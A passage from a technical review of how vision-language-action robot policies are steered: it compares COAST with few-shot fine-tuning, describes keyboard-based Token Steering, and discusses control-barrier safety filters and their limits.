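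Another way to steer a policy is to choose its starting noise. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a second network to make this choice. The method avoids editing activations but requires training the extra network.

### Fine-tuning on a few rollouts

Miao and colleagues compared COAST with fine-tuning the policy to imitate its own successful rollouts, taken from a small sample. To limit the changes, they trained small matrices added to the network's weights and a few layers that handle the actions. The table gives the change in average task success, in percentage points.

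| Policy and benchmark | Fine-tuning | COAST, global |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | −3 | +33 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | −3 | +23 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | −16 | +25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | +5 | +11 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | −9 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | −9 | +16 |

Fine-tuning lowered success in five of the six comparisons. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to so few rollouts, and their early trials support that explanation. In one trial, a policy's success rate on a MetaWorld task fell from 83% to zero after fine-tuning that included the vision component.

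The comparison was still unfair to fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues write in the main text that both methods used the same 15 rollouts, but in the appendix they report 30 for fine-tuning. Neither number includes the rollouts used to choose COAST's settings. On LIBERO, each version of COAST used 450 rollouts per task to test 30 settings, with 15 rollouts for each setting. Fine-tuning used one recipe for every task and benchmark.

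COAST's success rates on LIBERO are probably inflated too, as explained earlier, whereas the fine-tuning results fit 30 fresh rollouts.

Miao and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses the conceptor matrices to pick promising settings before any steered rollouts. On LIBERO, it reached 92% of the full sweep's success rate while testing 18 of 240 settings. COAST would therefore probably still do much better than this version of fine-tuning even if it tested fewer settings.

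However, a policy learns no new skills by imitating its own successes, and if it succeeded only once, it has almost nothing to imitate. Training on human demonstrations would be a stronger baseline. On LIBERO and MetaWorld, where Miao and colleagues cut the original training short, finishing that training would also be a stronger baseline.

Retraining can also be limited to part of a policy. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few demonstrations to find which attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) matter for a task, and fine-tunes only those. For π0.5, this meant training about 75 million parameters for roughly three hours. Steering is much quicker to set up and is easy to switch off, but tuning it can take hundreds of rollouts, which on a real robot may take longer than three hours of training.

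A fine-tuned policy runs as fast as the original once the added matrices are merged into its weights, but steering adds a little time to every prediction. COAST increased prediction time from 127 to 158 ms. Adding a single vector took just as long, so the delay came from the software that interrupts the network rather than from COAST's larger calculation.

### Correcting the robot by keyboard

A person watching a robot can often see the mistake and the right correction at once. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, let users correct π0-FAST by replacing some of its action tokens. They call the method Token Steering, and it works as follows:

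1. The user presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down.
2. The software converts this direction into joint velocities and holds them constant for a whole action chunk.
3. It encodes the chunk as tokens, using the same compression as the policy.
4. It puts the first few of these tokens at the start of the policy's output, and the policy generates the rest.

The policy can therefore adapt the rest of the movement to the scene. In a test with four blocks around a bowl, Chan and Kao told the robot to pick up "the block" and used the tokens to steer it towards one of them. With one token, the robot took the intended block in 38% of trials, not far above the 25% expected by chance. With two or four tokens, it took the intended block every time. More tokens also made the path less direct, and the hand tended to overshoot.

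Tokens inserted later in the sequence had less effect on which block the robot took. Chan and Kao attribute this to the token order, in which the slow waves that set the overall movement come before the fast ones that refine it. But the test partly guarantees this result, because the user's command is a constant velocity. A constant velocity contains no waves, only an average for each joint, and the compression puts those averages first, so later tokens from the user's sequence carry little or none of the command.

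The method also corrected errors in following instructions. For two of the four instructions tested, the policy always took the wrong block on its own and always took the right one with corrections. Users supplied less than a quarter of the tokens in the corrected rollouts.

Seven people then used the keyboard on two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. Success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time for successful attempts fell from 74 to 42 seconds.

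The second task was to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which takes three moves in the right order. π0-FAST has no memory of earlier moves and never completed the swap on its own. The share of the three moves completed rose from 16.7% to 93.8%.

These gains depend on a person's sight and memory as well as the method, so they aren't comparable with those of RoboIRS or COAST, which run unattended. Chan and Kao also didn't test the keyboard without the policy, so it is unclear how much the policy contributed. They expect that manual control alone would slam the drawer, whereas the policy slowed the push and closed the drawer gently.

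The main weakness of probe-based steering is that it requires finding a direction that represents the user's command. Token Steering avoids this because the command is already a velocity. However, it only works on policies that output tokens, so it can't be used on π0.5's action expert.

### Safety

None of these activation edits guarantees a limit on what the robot physically does. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller guarantees that a probe's reading stays within the limit, but the arm itself can still exceed it. RoboIRS and COAST have no comparable guarantee, even for a reading. The threshold for learned prompts limits how often new instructions lower task success, but doesn't limit collisions with people.

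Miao and colleagues recommend monitoring the output and recording every edit in use. They warn that a steered policy is hard to tell from an unmodified one by its actions alone, and that someone could use the same method to steer a robot towards failure.

Many output filters use *control barrier functions*, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive. A barrier function measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule, and the filter limits how quickly that distance can shrink. For example, a filter might let the robot's hand move at most 20% of the remaining distance to a glass in each step. From 10 cm away, the hand may move 2 cm closer, then 1.6 cm, then 1.28 cm, so it slows down and never touches the glass.

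AEGIS, the filter in *VLSA* (2025), changes a command only when it predicts that the command would violate a limit. It requires no retraining and has a mathematical proof that the robot stays within the limits. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds barrier constraints into the denoising steps, so the constraints shape the action chunk as the policy generates it.

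A proof of this kind depends on correct information about the scene. If the camera system places the glass 5 cm from its true position, the filter protects the wrong spot. The proof also covers only rules that someone has written as a measurable distance or speed. A collision filter would let the robot put a metal fork in the blender as long as the arm hit nothing on the way.

Steering can make the robot choose the banana, and a filter can keep the arm off the glass. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest combining the two but didn't test it. One risk is that when the filter changes the robot's path, it also changes the images and activations that the steering direction has to work on.
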